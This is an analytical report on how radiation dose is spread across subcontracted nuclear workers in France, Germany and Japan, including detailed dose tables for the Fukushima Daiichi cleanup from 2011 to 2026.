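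France's national dose register, SISERI, adds up each worker's doses across sites and employers, which was possible with American records in the 1980s only long afterwards. One case in the register shows why it matters to count doses over any twelve months, since a worker who received 23.49 mSv in 2023 was still over the limit for the twelve months to November 2024, although that dose did not count towards the calendar year 2024.

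The register may also include doses that a single company's records would miss. EDF wrote in 2025 that for many years nobody at its plants had exceeded 14 mSv in twelve months, but the highest dose ASNR reported for logistics and maintenance in 2024 was 19.59 mSv. Both statements can be right if that worker received some or all of the dose at other companies' sites.

Older records are less complete. The pipefitter told Gérard that his file had nothing for 1983 to 1987, the years when he remembered getting high doses. He thought this could no longer happen, because workers now get a reminder if they miss a month's dosimeter reading. But since January 2024 the register has accepted results only for workers whom employers formally classify as exposed. Employers keep the records of unclassified workers, whose doses should be small.

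Even a complete register can add up only the doses that dosimeters measured. Thébaud-Mony, whom Cadalen and colleagues quote, writes that outside workers hide exposures and leave their dosimeters behind because they can lose pay or a job if a reading is high.

Equivalent protection is also hard to achieve in practice. France Monredon, a doctor at the Loire plant, looked after 500 employees. She told Gérard that doctors in outside services specialising in nuclear work had 700 each, and that those in ordinary services, who see agency workers, had up to 3,000. She admitted the monitoring was not completely equivalent.

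Losing track of outside workers also affects research. Thébaud-Mony (2007) argued in an interview that subcontracting prevents the decades of medical follow-up needed to show how the work affects their health. According to Cadalen and colleagues, INWORKS, a study of cancer deaths among 308,297 French, British and American nuclear workers, included only the industry's direct employees. If so, it excluded outside workers, who receive most of the dose in France.

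The European rules make it much harder for a worker to start at a new site without a record of earlier doses. They don't limit how many workers an operator may bring in, and a good register even makes it easier to spread dose across workers, because a contractor can quickly see who has dose allowance left.

### Germany's limit for a whole working life

Germany limits a worker's occupational dose to 20 mSv a year, and section 77 of its Radiation Protection Act also caps the total over a working life at 400 mSv. After a worker reaches that cap, the authorities may allow up to 10 mSv more each year, but they must first consult an authorised doctor and the worker must agree in writing.

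Someone who received 20 mSv every year would reach the 400 mSv cap after 20 years. Over a 40-year career, the cap averages 10 mSv a year. It is far stricter than the formula American plants used before 1991, which would have allowed a 65-year-old a lifetime total of 2,350 mSv.

Boulanger told Gérard that he had received more than 500 mSv in 32 years and thought this was about average among his colleagues. If the dose built up evenly, a German employer would have had to restrict his work after about 25 years. At the ICRP's risk estimate of 5 percent per sievert, the German cap on career dose limits one person's added risk of a fatal cancer to about 2 percent.

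A working-life limit stops an employer from using the same person's full annual allowance every year, which an annual limit permits. But once a worker reaches 400 mSv, the employer can hire a younger one. A post that brings 16 mSv a year for 50 years has a collective dose of 800 person-mSv whether one person fills it or two, and the total may rise because the newcomer has to learn the job. A working-life limit also requires accurate records for 40 years or more, and a gap like the pipefitter's would make it impossible to apply.

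### A French proposal to bring the work back in-house

In July 2026 Cadalen and colleagues introduced a bill in the French National Assembly that would ban subcontracting in areas with a radiation risk and lower the annual dose limit to 5 mSv. The energy unions that the sponsors consulted all want operators to bring the work back in-house.

In 2024 about 3 percent of French nuclear workers, or roughly 2,700 people, received more than 5 mSv, and about 80 percent of them worked in logistics and maintenance. On its own, the lower limit would encourage spreading the dose across more workers. The scaled limit for a three-month contract would fall to 1.25 mSv, so the 300 person-mSv job would need 400 people and give a collective dose of 500 person-mSv.

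The ban on subcontracting could work against this, since EDF would have to employ everybody who entered a radiation area. If its present maintenance staff took the whole dose, they would average about 4 mSv, and many would exceed 5 mSv because the dose is so unevenly distributed. EDF would then have to hire many more people or pay to lower the radiation. The bill's ban would not prevent it from hiring some of them directly on short contracts.

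## Subcontracted maintenance workers in Japan before 2011

In the years before the Fukushima accident, contractors' workers received about 96 percent of the collective dose at Japanese nuclear plants, an even larger share than in France. They worked for chains of subcontractors that could be five companies deep. Japan had kept a national dose register since 1977, which avoided many of the gaps in the American records but did not limit how many people a plant could bring in.

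### From the utility to the fifth tier

Japanese law required an inspection of each reactor within 13 months of the last one. *Contract Workers in Japan's Nuclear Utility Industry* (Matsumoto, Hara and Nawata, 2014) reports that these inspections took 198 days on average at the large Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant between 1998 and 2004. The utility hired a main contractor, typically a plant maker such as Toshiba, Hitachi or Mitsubishi, which subcontracted tasks to smaller firms, and those firms subcontracted some of the tasks again. In 2001, TEPCO, the Tokyo utility that ran Fukushima Daiichi, recognised as many as five tiers of contractors there. Firms in the lowest two tiers had fewer than five employees on average.

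The table below shows who was responsible for what. It combines Matsumoto and colleagues' account of labour law with the Science Council of Japan's *放射線作業者の被ばくの一元管理について* (2010), a proposal for a single register of all radiation workers.

| Duty | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, instructing, training and paying a worker | The firm that employed the worker, at any tier |
| Safety and health across all the lower tiers | The senior contractor |
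| Measuring a worker's dose at the plant | The plant operator |
| Adding up doses from several sites | The worker's employer |
| Paying for damage from a nuclear accident | The utility alone |

The utility could not lawfully give orders to a contractor's workers. To direct workers itself, it had to use agency workers, and it then shared responsibility for their safety. Contracting therefore relieved it of an employer's duties and left much of the training to firms that were often too small to do it well. A labour ministry survey found that smaller firms gave safety training to a smaller share of their new workers. Regulators would also have had to check thousands of contractors, whereas only ten companies owned nuclear plants.

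Labour brokers operated below the contractors. A 1947 law banned most commercial labour supply to get rid of "bosses" who exploited workers, and Japan legalised some agency work only in 1985. In practice it was hard to tell a small contractor from somebody who only supplied people. Jobin, a sociologist who interviewed managers and temporary workers at Fukushima Daiichi in 2002, writes in *Dying for TEPCO?* that yakuza, members of organised crime groups, recruited workers in the poor districts of Tokyo, Yokohama and Osaka where day labourers look for work. Jobin thinks utilities first turned to subcontracting mainly to save on labour costs, and not necessarily to hide the collective dose.

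Matsumoto and colleagues tested whether utilities used contractors for their skills or to avoid an employer's duties. A large utility can keep its own specialists busy, so they expected it to use contractors less if skill was the reason. They expected it to use contractors more if the aim was to avoid responsibility for accidents and violations, because it has more reputation to lose from them. Between 1983 and 2009, employees made up about 16 percent of radiation workers at Hokkaido Electric, one of the smallest utilities, and 10 percent at TEPCO, the largest. The researchers concluded that avoiding responsibility was a main motive.

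This evidence is fairly weak. The study gave each utility a single figure for its size, so the comparison has only nine data points. A small utility also needs a full operating staff for its one or two reactors, which would raise its share of employees whatever its motives were.

### Who did the work

Kunio Horie, a freelance writer, worked undercover as a subcontracted nuclear worker in the late 1970s. These workers got the name "nuclear gypsies" from the title of his 1979 book. The name is derogatory to both the workers and the Roma, and "transient workers" describes them equally well. According to *Winners & Losers in Disaster*, Horie also wrote a 1979 exposé of his time at Fukushima, illustrated by the horror manga artist Shigeru Mizuki, and it was republished as a book after the 2011 accident.

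Most of the workers were farmers, fishermen or day labourers who needed extra income, and some were homeless, according to *Nuclear power plant workers in Japan*. They might work at the same plant two or three times a year or move on to others. One man did this for about ten years, mainly in the 1980s, and later wrote a post that Global Voices partly translated in *Japan a nuclear gypsy’s tale* (2011). He recalled that he had been travelling between plants for two years when he first worked inside a steam generator, at the Genkai plant in southern Japan. He also noticed the contempt in the name "nuclear gypsy".

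Recruiters did not always tell people what the work involved. Kunio Murai, a struggling farmer, took a job at a nuclear plant that paid three times what he could earn elsewhere, and was told the work would be janitorial. WhoWhatWhy's *Meet the Nuclear Gypsies*, which excerpts a 1999 Los Angeles Times article, describes how a superior sent him and a co-worker to mop up radioactive cooling water in 1970, wearing ordinary rubber gloves and no masks.

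Jobin points out that contract workers also included highly qualified technicians who supervised maintenance, and that pay and conditions varied widely with a firm's place in the subcontracting chain.

### How the dose was divided

The 1991 figures below come from Watanabe's *Workers’ radiation exposure at Japanese nuclear facilities (2003)*, with averages calculated from the totals. The other figures come from Okuyama's *Radiation doses 4 times larger for 'outside workers' at nuclear plants*, a newspaper article based on the utilities' reports to the regulator. Japanese fiscal years run from April to March.

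| Plants and fiscal year | Group | Workers | Average dose | Collective dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plants, 1991 | Utility staff | 6,646 | 0.4 mSv | 2.86 person-sieverts |
| | Contractors | 50,597 | 1.1 mSv | 56.06 person-sieverts |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2009 | Utility staff | 1,108 | 0.8 mSv | 0.85 person-sieverts |
| | Contractors | 9,195 | 1.5 mSv | 14 person-sieverts |
| All except the two Fukushima plants, 2010 | Utility staff | 7,701 | 0.3 mSv | 2 person-sieverts |
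| | Contractors | 55,260 | 1.1 mSv | 59 person-sieverts |

Contractors received most of the collective dose partly because they made up nearly nine tenths of the workforce, but they also had higher individual doses. The difference was greatest at the highest doses. In fiscal 2010, none of the 281 people who received more than 15 mSv was a utility employee. At Fukushima Daiichi the year before, only two of the 257 people who received more than 10 mSv worked for TEPCO.

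*Workers' Radiation Exposure Data for FY2009* (Watanabe, 2010) reports a national collective dose of 82.08 person-sieverts for fiscal 2009. If the 9,210 utility employees in radiation work that year had received all of it, they would have averaged 8.9 mSv each. As in France, the legal limits alone did not force utilities to use contractors on this scale, although some specialists would have received well over the average and many employees had other jobs.

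Between 1991 and 2009 the collective dose rose by 39 percent and the number of workers by 46 percent, so the average individual dose barely changed, at about 1 mSv. These figures don't prove that plants were spreading the dose, because Japan was building more reactors, and Matsumoto and colleagues found that the number of workers per reactor fell gradually between 1983 and 2009. But the collective dose per reactor was still high. It averaged about 1.5 person-sieverts across Japan's 54 reactors in fiscal 2009, compared with 0.84 person-sieverts in the United States in 2011.

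### The dose register and the handbook

The Radiation Effects Association, a foundation, has run the central dose register for nuclear workers since November 1977. Nuclear operators and plant builders pay for it, and operators send in their dose records once a year (Asano and Ito, 2019, *Experience and Perspective on Radiation Dose Registry in Japan*). By March 2011 the register held records on 451,445 people, according to *放射線影響協会・放射線従事者中央登録センター* (2012), an entry in the online nuclear encyclopaedia ATOMICA.

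A yearly update is too slow for workers who change plants every few weeks, so each worker also has a dose handbook. ATOMICA's *放射線管理手帳* (2002) compares it to a bank passbook. The handbook contains the worker's photograph and registration number, and records of earlier doses, medical examinations and radiation training. Manufacturers had made such books for their own staff since the 1950s, and a standard national version came into full use in April 1979.

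To get a handbook for a worker, the employer filled in a blank one and sent it to an authorised issuing office. The office applied to the register, where staff checked that the worker was not already listed under another number. This check should have stopped anyone from getting a second handbook with a clean dose history. The office then added the number and put an official seal on the photograph. At the plant, the operator checked the worker's identity and dose history before allowing entry to radiation areas. After that, the employer had to keep the handbook up to date.

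Japanese workers were supposed to arrive with a record of their earlier doses, whereas an American jumper's earlier dose might reach the NRC's file only long after the job. The register also added up each worker's doses from all workplaces, so it could reveal totals that the plants' separate returns missed. In fiscal 2009 the returns showed nobody above 20 mSv, but the register showed seven people between 20 and 25 mSv.

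The Science Council's figures suggest that the system did enforce the annual limit:

| Fiscal year | Collective dose, nuclear register | Nuclear workers at 20–50 mSv | Nuclear workers above 50 mSv | General medical workers above 50 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 87.5 person-sieverts | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 2003 | 100.1 person-sieverts | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 2004 | 79.6 person-sieverts | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2005 | 68.3 person-sieverts | 1 | 0 | 7 |
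| 2006 | 68.9 person-sieverts | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2007 | 80.3 person-sieverts | 5 | 0 | 12 |

Medicine had no comparable register. Several private companies measured doses for hospitals and could not combine their records on the same person, so more medical workers may have exceeded 50 mSv than the records showed. Nuclear plants also controlled access to radiation areas much more strictly than hospitals did, so the register alone does not explain the difference between the two fields.

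Most university research reactors did not take part in the system, and doses from some 5,000 other radiation sites, such as hospitals and factories, generally did not count. The law only required employers to ask about earlier exposure at a medical examination, and they could accept the worker's word if there was no record. Watanabe, who works for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, wrote that some workers never received their handbooks. Jobin reports that transient workers could not find out their cumulative dose. The handbook was meant to tell them, but it was little use to workers whose employers kept it. CNIC also objected that the government left subcontractors to manage their workers' doses, which the state does in most Western countries and South Korea.

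Even without these gaps, the register would have limited only individual doses. The collective dose was 47 percent higher in fiscal 2003 than in fiscal 2005, though nobody exceeded 50 mSv in either year. The association's data showed this difference, but no limit on collective dose required anyone to act on it.

### When a worker had no allowance left

Japan's limits followed the ICRP's and allowed 50 mSv in a single year, but most workers stayed well below that. In fiscal 2003, the register listed 1,038 nuclear plant workers with doses between 15 and 20 mSv and only 6 between 20 and 25 mSv. The sharp drop suggests that plants or contractors were taking people off radiation work near 20 mSv, the yearly average that the five-year limit allows.

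An employer could then move the worker to a low-dose job, lay them off, or send them home until the next period. A large contractor might have other work to offer, but a fifth-tier firm with four employees probably had none. At 20 mSv each, its crew could take only 80 person-mSv a year, after which the firm needed new people or lost the work. Jobin writes that plants rotated workers to hold down individual doses, and that day labourers returned to the districts they had come from when the job ended.

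The supply of replacements strongly affects how employers respond when a worker nears a dose limit. In a 2009 survey of 378 hospitals and clinics, published by the Science Council, 45 percent said they would reassign anyone at risk of exceeding 20 or 50 mSv in a year, or take similar steps. Another 34 percent would only issue a warning because they had nobody to spare. A nuclear plant could easily meet the same limit by asking its contractors for more people.

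As in the United States, workers had a reason to hide their doses. Small employers did too, because a firm without enough workers under the dose limits could lose its contract. The plant operator measured the doses, so a firm could not invent low figures, but it could delay recording doses from a worker's previous job. Like American jumpers, people with unused dose allowances were attractive to employers. Because replacements were cheap, the utility had little reason to pay to reduce radiation levels.

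### Compensation and the leukaemia criterion

Kazuyuki Iwasa, who had worked at the Tsuruga plant, was the first subcontracted nuclear worker to seek compensation for radiation exposure. Press Panorama (2011) reports that doctors diagnosed him with radiation burns, but that after 16 years of litigation the courts had still not accepted that his work had caused his illness.

For leukaemia, the labour ministry set a dose criterion in a notice of 1976. The worker's total dose must be at least

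5 mSv × years employed in radiation work

as Iida (2026), in *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, describes it. Somebody who worked for one year needs 5 mSv, and somebody who worked for ten years needs 50 mSv. For an individual who meets it, the criterion is fairly generous. At the ICRP's 5 percent per sievert, 5 mSv adds about 1 in 4,000 to the risk of a fatal cancer of any kind, so radiation probably didn't cause most of the leukaemias that qualify at that dose.

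Few people received compensation, though. In May 2011 the labour minister told parliament that the government had recognised ten nuclear plant workers with leukaemia or other cancers, the lowest dose among them being 5.4 mSv. Three earlier cases, which the prime minister acknowledged in 2002, were all contract workers who had died. By comparison, the collective dose for fiscal 2002 to 2007 alone adds up to 485 person-sieverts, which implies about 24 eventual deaths on the linear model, although the ICRP advises against this kind of forecast.

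Workers whose illness was recognised as occupational could still lose a lawsuit against the utility. Mitsuaki Nagao received 70 mSv at the two Fukushima plants between 1977 and 1982, and doctors diagnosed him with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 1998. Support groups helped him get the cancer recognised as an occupational disease, and he then sued TEPCO. The court dismissed his case in 2009, and Jobin says the judge did not examine the medical opinions in his favour.

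Spreading the dose also makes it harder for workers to qualify for compensation. Suppose a one-year job involves 1,000 person-mSv, ignoring overhead. If 50 people share it, each receives 20 mSv, and any who later develop leukaemia meet the dose criterion. If 250 people share it, each receives 4 mSv and none meets the criterion, although the expected number of radiation-induced cancers under the linear model is the same in both groups.

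## The Fukushima Daiichi cleanup since 2011

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The government raised the individual dose limit from 100 to 250 mSv for the emergency, and about 20,000 people worked under the higher limit before it declared the emergency over on 16 December 2011. Since then, the ordinary Japanese limits of 50 mSv in a year and 100 mSv in five years have applied. Only one person has exceeded 50 mSv in a year since April 2012, but the collective dose over that period is about 625 person-sieverts, more than twice the 264 of the first thirteen months.

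### The 250 mSv limit

On 14 March 2011, the health and labour ministry raised Japan's legal dose limit for emergency work from 100 mSv to 250 mSv, for Fukushima Daiichi only. *Responses and Actions Taken by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare*, the ministry's regularly updated account of the cleanup, gives the reasons. The ICRP advised keeping doses below about 500 mSv in a serious accident, except to save lives. Doses under 250 mSv were unlikely to cause acute symptoms, and the government's Radiation Council agreed to the figure. The Soviet authorities had also used a 250 mSv limit for most Chernobyl workers in 1986.

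Iida, who works for an occupational health centre in Tokyo, accepts that the ministry was under pressure. He objects that it rushed its consultation and has never properly explained the new limit or checked whether it was valid. In 2016 the ministry also allowed a limit of 250 mSv for future accidents, but only for key members of designated emergency teams.

The government lowered the dose limit from 250 mSv back to 100 mSv in stages. The lower limit applied to new workers from 1 November 2011, except for certain urgent tasks in and around the reactor buildings, and to nearly everyone else from 16 December. About 50 TEPCO specialists, who knew how to run the cooling systems and hold back radioactive releases, kept the 250 mSv limit until 30 April 2012.

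### Why TEPCO's own staff received the highest doses

Contractors' workers received nearly all the highest doses during normal maintenance at Japanese plants, but during the emergency the operator's own employees received most of them. The table covers March 2011 to March 2012, including a few months after the emergency ended.

| Dose | TEPCO staff | Contractors' workers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 250 mSv | 6 | 0 |
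| 100–250 mSv | 144 | 24 |
| 50–100 mSv | 443 | 327 |
| 20–50 mSv | 630 | 2,660 |
| 10–20 mSv | 491 | 2,897 |
| 10 mSv or less | 1,701 | 11,815 |
| Total workers | 3,415 | 17,723 |
| Average dose | 25.2 mSv | 10.1 mSv |
| Highest dose | 679 mSv | 238 mSv |

TEPCO staff made up 16 percent of the workforce but 86 percent of the people above 100 mSv, largely because most of the replacement workers arrived after doses had fallen. Only 3,982 people worked at the site in March 2011, and in those three weeks they received about 86 person-sieverts, almost a third of the thirteen-month total. TEPCO's staff averaged 32 mSv that month. By July the contractors had nearly three times as many people there as in March, but the average dose for the month had fallen to 2.3 mSv.

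Skill is the other part of the explanation. A contractor can train someone in a day to clear rubble, but not to keep a damaged reactor cool. After December 2011 the ministry kept a category of "specified high-dose work" for tasks like reactor cooling, with a limit of 100 mSv, and only TEPCO employees ever did it.

The excess over 100 mSv per person added up to only about 6 person-sieverts, or 2 percent of the total dose, leaving out the six people above 250 mSv and using the midpoints of the ministry's dose bands. Sixty more people could have taken this excess at 100 mSv each, if TEPCO had had enough people with the right training and could have got them there in time.

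The six people above 250 mSv exceeded that level because of radioactive material they had taken into their bodies. No one at the site received more than 200 mSv from external radiation. According to MHLW, the six had probably worked in the main control room without charcoal filters in their masks, and had eaten and drunk there after a hydrogen explosion on 12 March contaminated the air. One person's internal dose alone was 590 mSv. Ordinary dosimeters don't measure internal dose, and the plant's whole-body counters could not be used, so the overexposures were not discovered until June. TEPCO generally dated the intake of radioactive material to 12 March. If that is right, these people received most of their dose while the limit was still 100 mSv, and better use of masks would have protected them more than any limit.

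### Missing dosimeters, missing names and lead plates

The tsunami disabled many of the plant's alarm dosimeters. From 15 to 30 March, TEPCO gave some work groups a single dosimeter and recorded its reading for everyone in the group, as Soviet units had done at Chernobyl. TEPCO said it had chosen groups in areas where exposure was nearly constant. The ministry pointed out that highly radioactive debris was scattered across the site, so one worker could have received far more than the person with the dosimeter. TEPCO borrowed dosimeters from other plants and had one for each worker by 1 April.

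The system for linking doses to people also failed. Workers wrote their names, employers and readings on paper when they returned a dosimeter, and many entries were wrong or incomplete. At the end of July 2011, TEPCO could not trace as many as 174 of the people in these records. It published names on its website and hired investigators, but ten people remain untraced.

Internal doses took even longer to correct, since some contractors had calculated them using their own methods. In 2013 the ministry revised the doses of 450 workers and raised 431 of them, by an average of 5 mSv and in one case by 48.9 mSv. It also corrected plain errors for 29 workers, and revised another 142 doses in 2014. Some people had therefore worked for two or three years with recorded totals that were too low.

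In these cases the records were wrong because equipment and methods had failed. Some workers also deliberately lowered their recorded doses in 2011 by covering their dosimeters with lead plates. They had the same motive as American jumpers and as subcontracted workers in Japan before the accident.

In October 2012 the ministry responded with seven instructions. Workers were to wear coveralls with a transparent chest pocket, so that a supervisor could see the dosimeter. Most workers also had a second device, a glass badge, and the plant was to record whichever reading was higher. Another instruction told employers to exchange workers with a high accumulated dose for workers with a low one. With this instruction, a regulator recommended dose spreading as a way to prevent cheating. Spreading probably weakens the motive to cheat if the high-dose worker gets another job, but it also exposes an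 extra person to overhead dose.

Under the May 2025 version of MHLW's *Guidelines on Occupational Safety and Health Management at the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi* (2015), TEPCO and its main contractors must now also investigate when a worker's dosimeter reading is below about 5 to 10 percent of the alarm setting, or of the highest reading in the same group. This check would flag a dosimeter left in a locker, but not one covered by a lead plate that cut its reading by half.

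### The dose year by year

The figures for fiscal 2025 come from MHLW's *Exposure Dose Distribution of the Workers at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2026), and the rest come from the ministry's longer account. The collective dose is the number of TEPCO staff times their average dose, plus the number of contractors' workers times theirs.

| Fiscal year (from April) | Workers | Average dose | Collective dose | Contractors' share | Workers above 20 mSv |
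|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, with March 2011 | 21,138 | 12.50 mSv | 264.4 person-Sv | 68% | 4,234 |
| 2012 | 13,742 | 5.74 mSv | 78.8 person-Sv | 91% | 738 |
| 2013 | 14,746 | 5.25 mSv | 77.4 person-Sv | 93% | 660 |
| 2014 | 20,730 | 5.04 mSv | 104.6 person-Sv | 96% | 1,007 |
| 2015 | 18,196 | 4.27 mSv | 77.7 person-Sv | 96% | 598 |
| 2016 | 15,835 | 2.90 mSv | 45.9 person-Sv | 95% | 216 |
| 2017 | 13,943 | 2.69 mSv | 37.5 person-Sv | 95% | 74 |
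| 2018 | 11,306 | 2.44 mSv | 27.6 person-Sv | 95% | 0 |
| 2019 | 10,708 | 2.54 mSv | 27.2 person-Sv | 95% | 0 |
| 2020 | 10,319 | 2.60 mSv | 26.8 person-Sv | 95% | 0 |
| 2021 | 10,137 | 2.51 mSv | 25.5 person-Sv | 95% | 0 |
| 2022 | 11,314 | 2.16 mSv | 24.4 person-Sv | 95% | 0 |
| 2023 | 11,945 | 2.18 mSv | 26.0 person-Sv | 97% | 0 |
| 2024 | 11,909 | 2.08 mSv | 24.8 person-Sv | 96% | 0 |
| 2025 | 12,030 | 1.75 mSv | 21.0 person-Sv | 97% | 0 |

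The total collective dose over the fifteen years is about 890 person-sieverts, or 1.5 percent of UNSCEAR's estimate for the Chernobyl recovery workers. The contractors' share returned to its usual level within three years.

The site still has the highest collective dose of any Japanese nuclear plant. Jiji Press' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* (2026) reports a total of 20.97 person-sieverts for fiscal 2025. The next highest was 2.22, at the Takahama plant, which had four reactors running.

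The 53,000 in Jiji's headline is the sum of fifteen yearly counts of workers who received more than 5 mSv in the year, so a worker who exceeded that dose in four different years is evidently counted four times. Adding up the ministry's yearly figures in the same way gives about 51,600. For the five years to March 2026 they add up to 8,890, but only 6,195 different people received more than 5 mSv over the whole period.

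### Why the average dose fell

The average dose per worker at Fukushima Daiichi fell by 70 percent between fiscal 2012 and 2025. The total dose fell at some times and was spread across more workers at others, and either change can lower the average.

| Period | Change in workers | Change in collective dose | Change in average dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2012 to 2025 | −12% | −73% | −70% |
| Fiscal 2013 to 2014 | +41% | +35% | −4% |
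| Fiscal 2021 to 2024 | +17% | −3% | −17% |

Over the whole period, the average dose per worker fell because the collective dose fell by nearly three quarters, not because more workers shared it. The workforce shrank, so the average fell slightly less than the collective dose.

In fiscal 2014, by contrast, thousands of extra workers came to the site as TEPCO rushed to build facilities for treating contaminated water. The average dose per worker fell slightly, which on its own would suggest that radiation protection had improved a little, but the collective dose rose by a third and the number of people above 20 mSv rose by half. Iida adds that work accidents doubled that year, from 32 to 64.

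An increase in workers also explains most of the fall in average dose between fiscal 2021 and 2024, though this wasn't spreading in the usual sense. The number of workers with 1 mSv or less rose by about 2,000, while the number above 5 mSv hardly changed, from 1,827 to 1,842, so the people in high-dose jobs were no better off. In fiscal 2025 the number above 5 mSv fell to 1,516.

It is harder to establish how much of the long-term fall came from lower radiation levels, because the work also changed. Monthly figures give some indication, since they leave out most of the effect of people coming and going during the year. In March 2012 the site had 5,875 workers, who received an average of 1.26 mSv that month. In March 2026 it had 8,328, who received an average of 0.26 mSv, so their combined dose was less than a third of the earlier one. Radiation levels had probably fallen a great deal, since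 the ministry's guidelines tell TEPCO to pave the ground and remove or isolate contaminated material. Much of the work had probably also moved to cleaner places, since the reactor buildings remain highly radioactive.

### When the five-year count starts again

Japan counts the five-year limit in fixed blocks. One block ended on 31 March 2026, and every worker's total reset to zero the next day. Of the 21,450 people who worked at the site during that block, 221 received more than 50 mSv, all of them contractors' workers. The highest total was 77.87 mSv, according to MHLW, so that worker could lawfully have received another 22 mSv on 31 March and 50 mSv the next day.

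Fixed five-year blocks leave the same gap that Melville criticised in the American calendar quarters. A worker could lawfully receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next, a total of 200 mSv in four years. If the limit applied to any five consecutive years, as the French annual limit applies to any twelve months, the worker could receive at most 100 mSv in those four years.

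TEPCO has its own target of 20 mSv a year, so the gap is mostly theoretical. A worker who stays within the target every year cannot exceed 100 mSv in any five years, and nobody has exceeded the target since fiscal 2018. Some workers come close to it, and the highest dose in fiscal 2025 was 19.80 mSv.

The limits could also cause the site to run out of experienced people. This risk was most serious just after the emergency, when 593 TEPCO employees had received more than 50 mSv, half the normal five-year limit, and 150 of them had received more than the full limit. The government kept 50 specialists on the higher limit until April 2012, which suggests that it was reluctant to lose them.

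Today the annual target is the tighter constraint. TEPCO's *Evaluation of the exposure dose of workers engaged in radiation work* (2026) reports that nine workers employed by contractors received more than 10 mSv in April 2026. The highest dose was 12.8 mSv, which left that worker 7.2 mSv for the other eleven months. By the end of June, 22 people had passed 10 mSv. Their employers will have to move most of them to low-dose jobs or replace them with people who may take longer to do the same task.

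Retirement may become a bigger problem than dose. Between April and June 2026, 47 percent of the contractors' workers at the site were 50 or older, and decommissioning is officially scheduled to finish between 2041 and 2051.

Across the whole site, 9,542 workers received a combined dose of about 4.6 person-sieverts in those three months. At that rate, the total for fiscal 2026 would be about 18 person-sieverts, lower than in any year since the accident. This is only a rough estimate, because high-dose jobs are not spread evenly over the year.

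### Preparing to remove fuel debris from Unit 2

The melted fuel in the three reactors has mixed with other material and hardened into fuel debris. In fiscal 2024 TEPCO removed a first small fragment from Unit 2, and workers received most of the known dose from that job while preparing for it.

TEPCO planned to send an arm-like device through X-6, an existing opening in the steel containment vessel around the reactor. Removing the hatch that covered the opening could have let radioactive dust into the building, so workers first set up three connected isolation rooms in front of it. They finished the second room on 30 March 2023 and the third on 14 April, according to TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所 2号機原子炉格納容器 内部調査･試験的取り出し作業の準備状況* (2023). The rooms contained pressurized nitrogen to hold the dust back, and staff monitored dust levels around the rooms from a remote control room.

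TEPCO had hoped to start cutting the hatch bolts in late April but began on 19 June. Work on the 24 sets of bolts and nuts lasted until 12 October, according to TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所 2号機原子炉格納容器 内部調査･試験的取り出し作業 X-6ペネハッチの開放* (2023). Workers opened the hatch by about 10 degrees on 13 October, then opened it fully in 26 minutes on 16 October.

According to Iida, TEPCO told campaigners and officials in April 2024 that it had planned a collective dose of 3,000 person-mSv for the isolation rooms and the hatch, that workers had received about that much, and that the highest individual total was about 41 mSv. The collective dose for this work was roughly a ninth of the total for the entire site in fiscal 2023.

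Nobody at the site has received more than 19.9 mSv in a single year since fiscal 2018, so the 41 mSv must have built up over at least three fiscal years. The individual limits and TEPCO's target therefore allowed one person to take part in a very high-dose job for years, as long as the dose was spread out over that time.

The published totals give only a minimum for the number of workers. The highest dose was 41 mSv. If everyone had received that much, the job would have needed 74 people, so there must have been more. With an average of 20 mSv, there would have been 150 workers, and each millisievert of overhead per person would have added 150 person-mSv, or 5 percent of the total.

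Opening the hatch is the one part of the job with published figures for the effect of protective measures. In Toshiba Energy Systems' *被ばく低減対策好事例集*, a collection of good practice on a ministry training site, the dose is 1,224 person-mSv without the measures and 655 with them. The compilers left the space for worker-days blank. The measures were:

- remote tools for cleaning the opening, working the airtight doors and opening the hatch
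- movable shields, a shielded pallet for carrying equipment, and shielding inside the isolation rooms
- a shielded box for radioactive deposits that fell out when the hatch opened
- practice on a mock-up in a factory, so that workers would need less time on site
- a command post outside the building, where radiation levels were low, and wireless dosimeters that supervisors could read from there

The higher figure must be an estimate, since nobody opened the hatch without these measures, and the company had an interest in showing a large saving. If the saving of 569 person-mSv is about right, it equals about 28 yearly allowances at TEPCO's target of 20 mSv. Bringing in 28 more people would also have kept everyone within the target, but the collective dose would have been nearly twice as high.

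TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had installed a structure at Unit 2's X-6 that seals the inside of the containment vessel off from the building, and a connecting pipe that shields people from the vessel's radiation. TEPCO plans to use both for further investigation and trial removal.

### A duty that depends on the collective dose

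The ministry's guidelines for Fukushima Daiichi impose extra duties for any job whose planned collective dose may exceed 1 person-sievert, however low the individual doses are. The Unit 2 job came under this rule, which has no counterpart in the American, Soviet or French cases.

For such a job, TEPCO must ask its main contractors for ideas on reducing the dose before it places the order. Whoever runs the job then prepares a plan that estimates the collective dose with and without the protective measures, and sends it to the local labour inspection office before work starts. The plan must consider remote methods, removing radioactive material first, shielding, distance, and shorter routes between the rest areas and the work, which directly reduce overhead dose. Afterwards, the planned and actual doses must be compared for each step, and TEPCO and its contractors must investigate any overrun.

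This comes closer to an aggregate limit than anything the NRC adopted, but it is only a trigger, and a job of 3 person-sieverts can still go ahead if the plan is in order. The dose for the Unit 2 job was almost exactly as planned, so the job was much better controlled than the San Onofre repair, which took six times the estimated dose. But a generous estimate is easy to meet, so matching the plan is weak evidence that the plan was demanding.

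A fixed threshold also gives planners a reason to split a job. Three orders of 0.9 person-sieverts would each fall below it. MHLW partly deals with this by telling TEPCO to plan dose reductions for a building as a whole when it orders several small jobs there, but the duty to report to the labour office still depends on the planned dose of each job.

The guidelines also state that protecting workers from radiation can create other risks. A mask narrows the field of view, heavy protective clothing slows the walk to the work area and makes heatstroke more likely, and shorter shifts leave less time to keep the workplace tidy.

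### Criticism by United Nations experts

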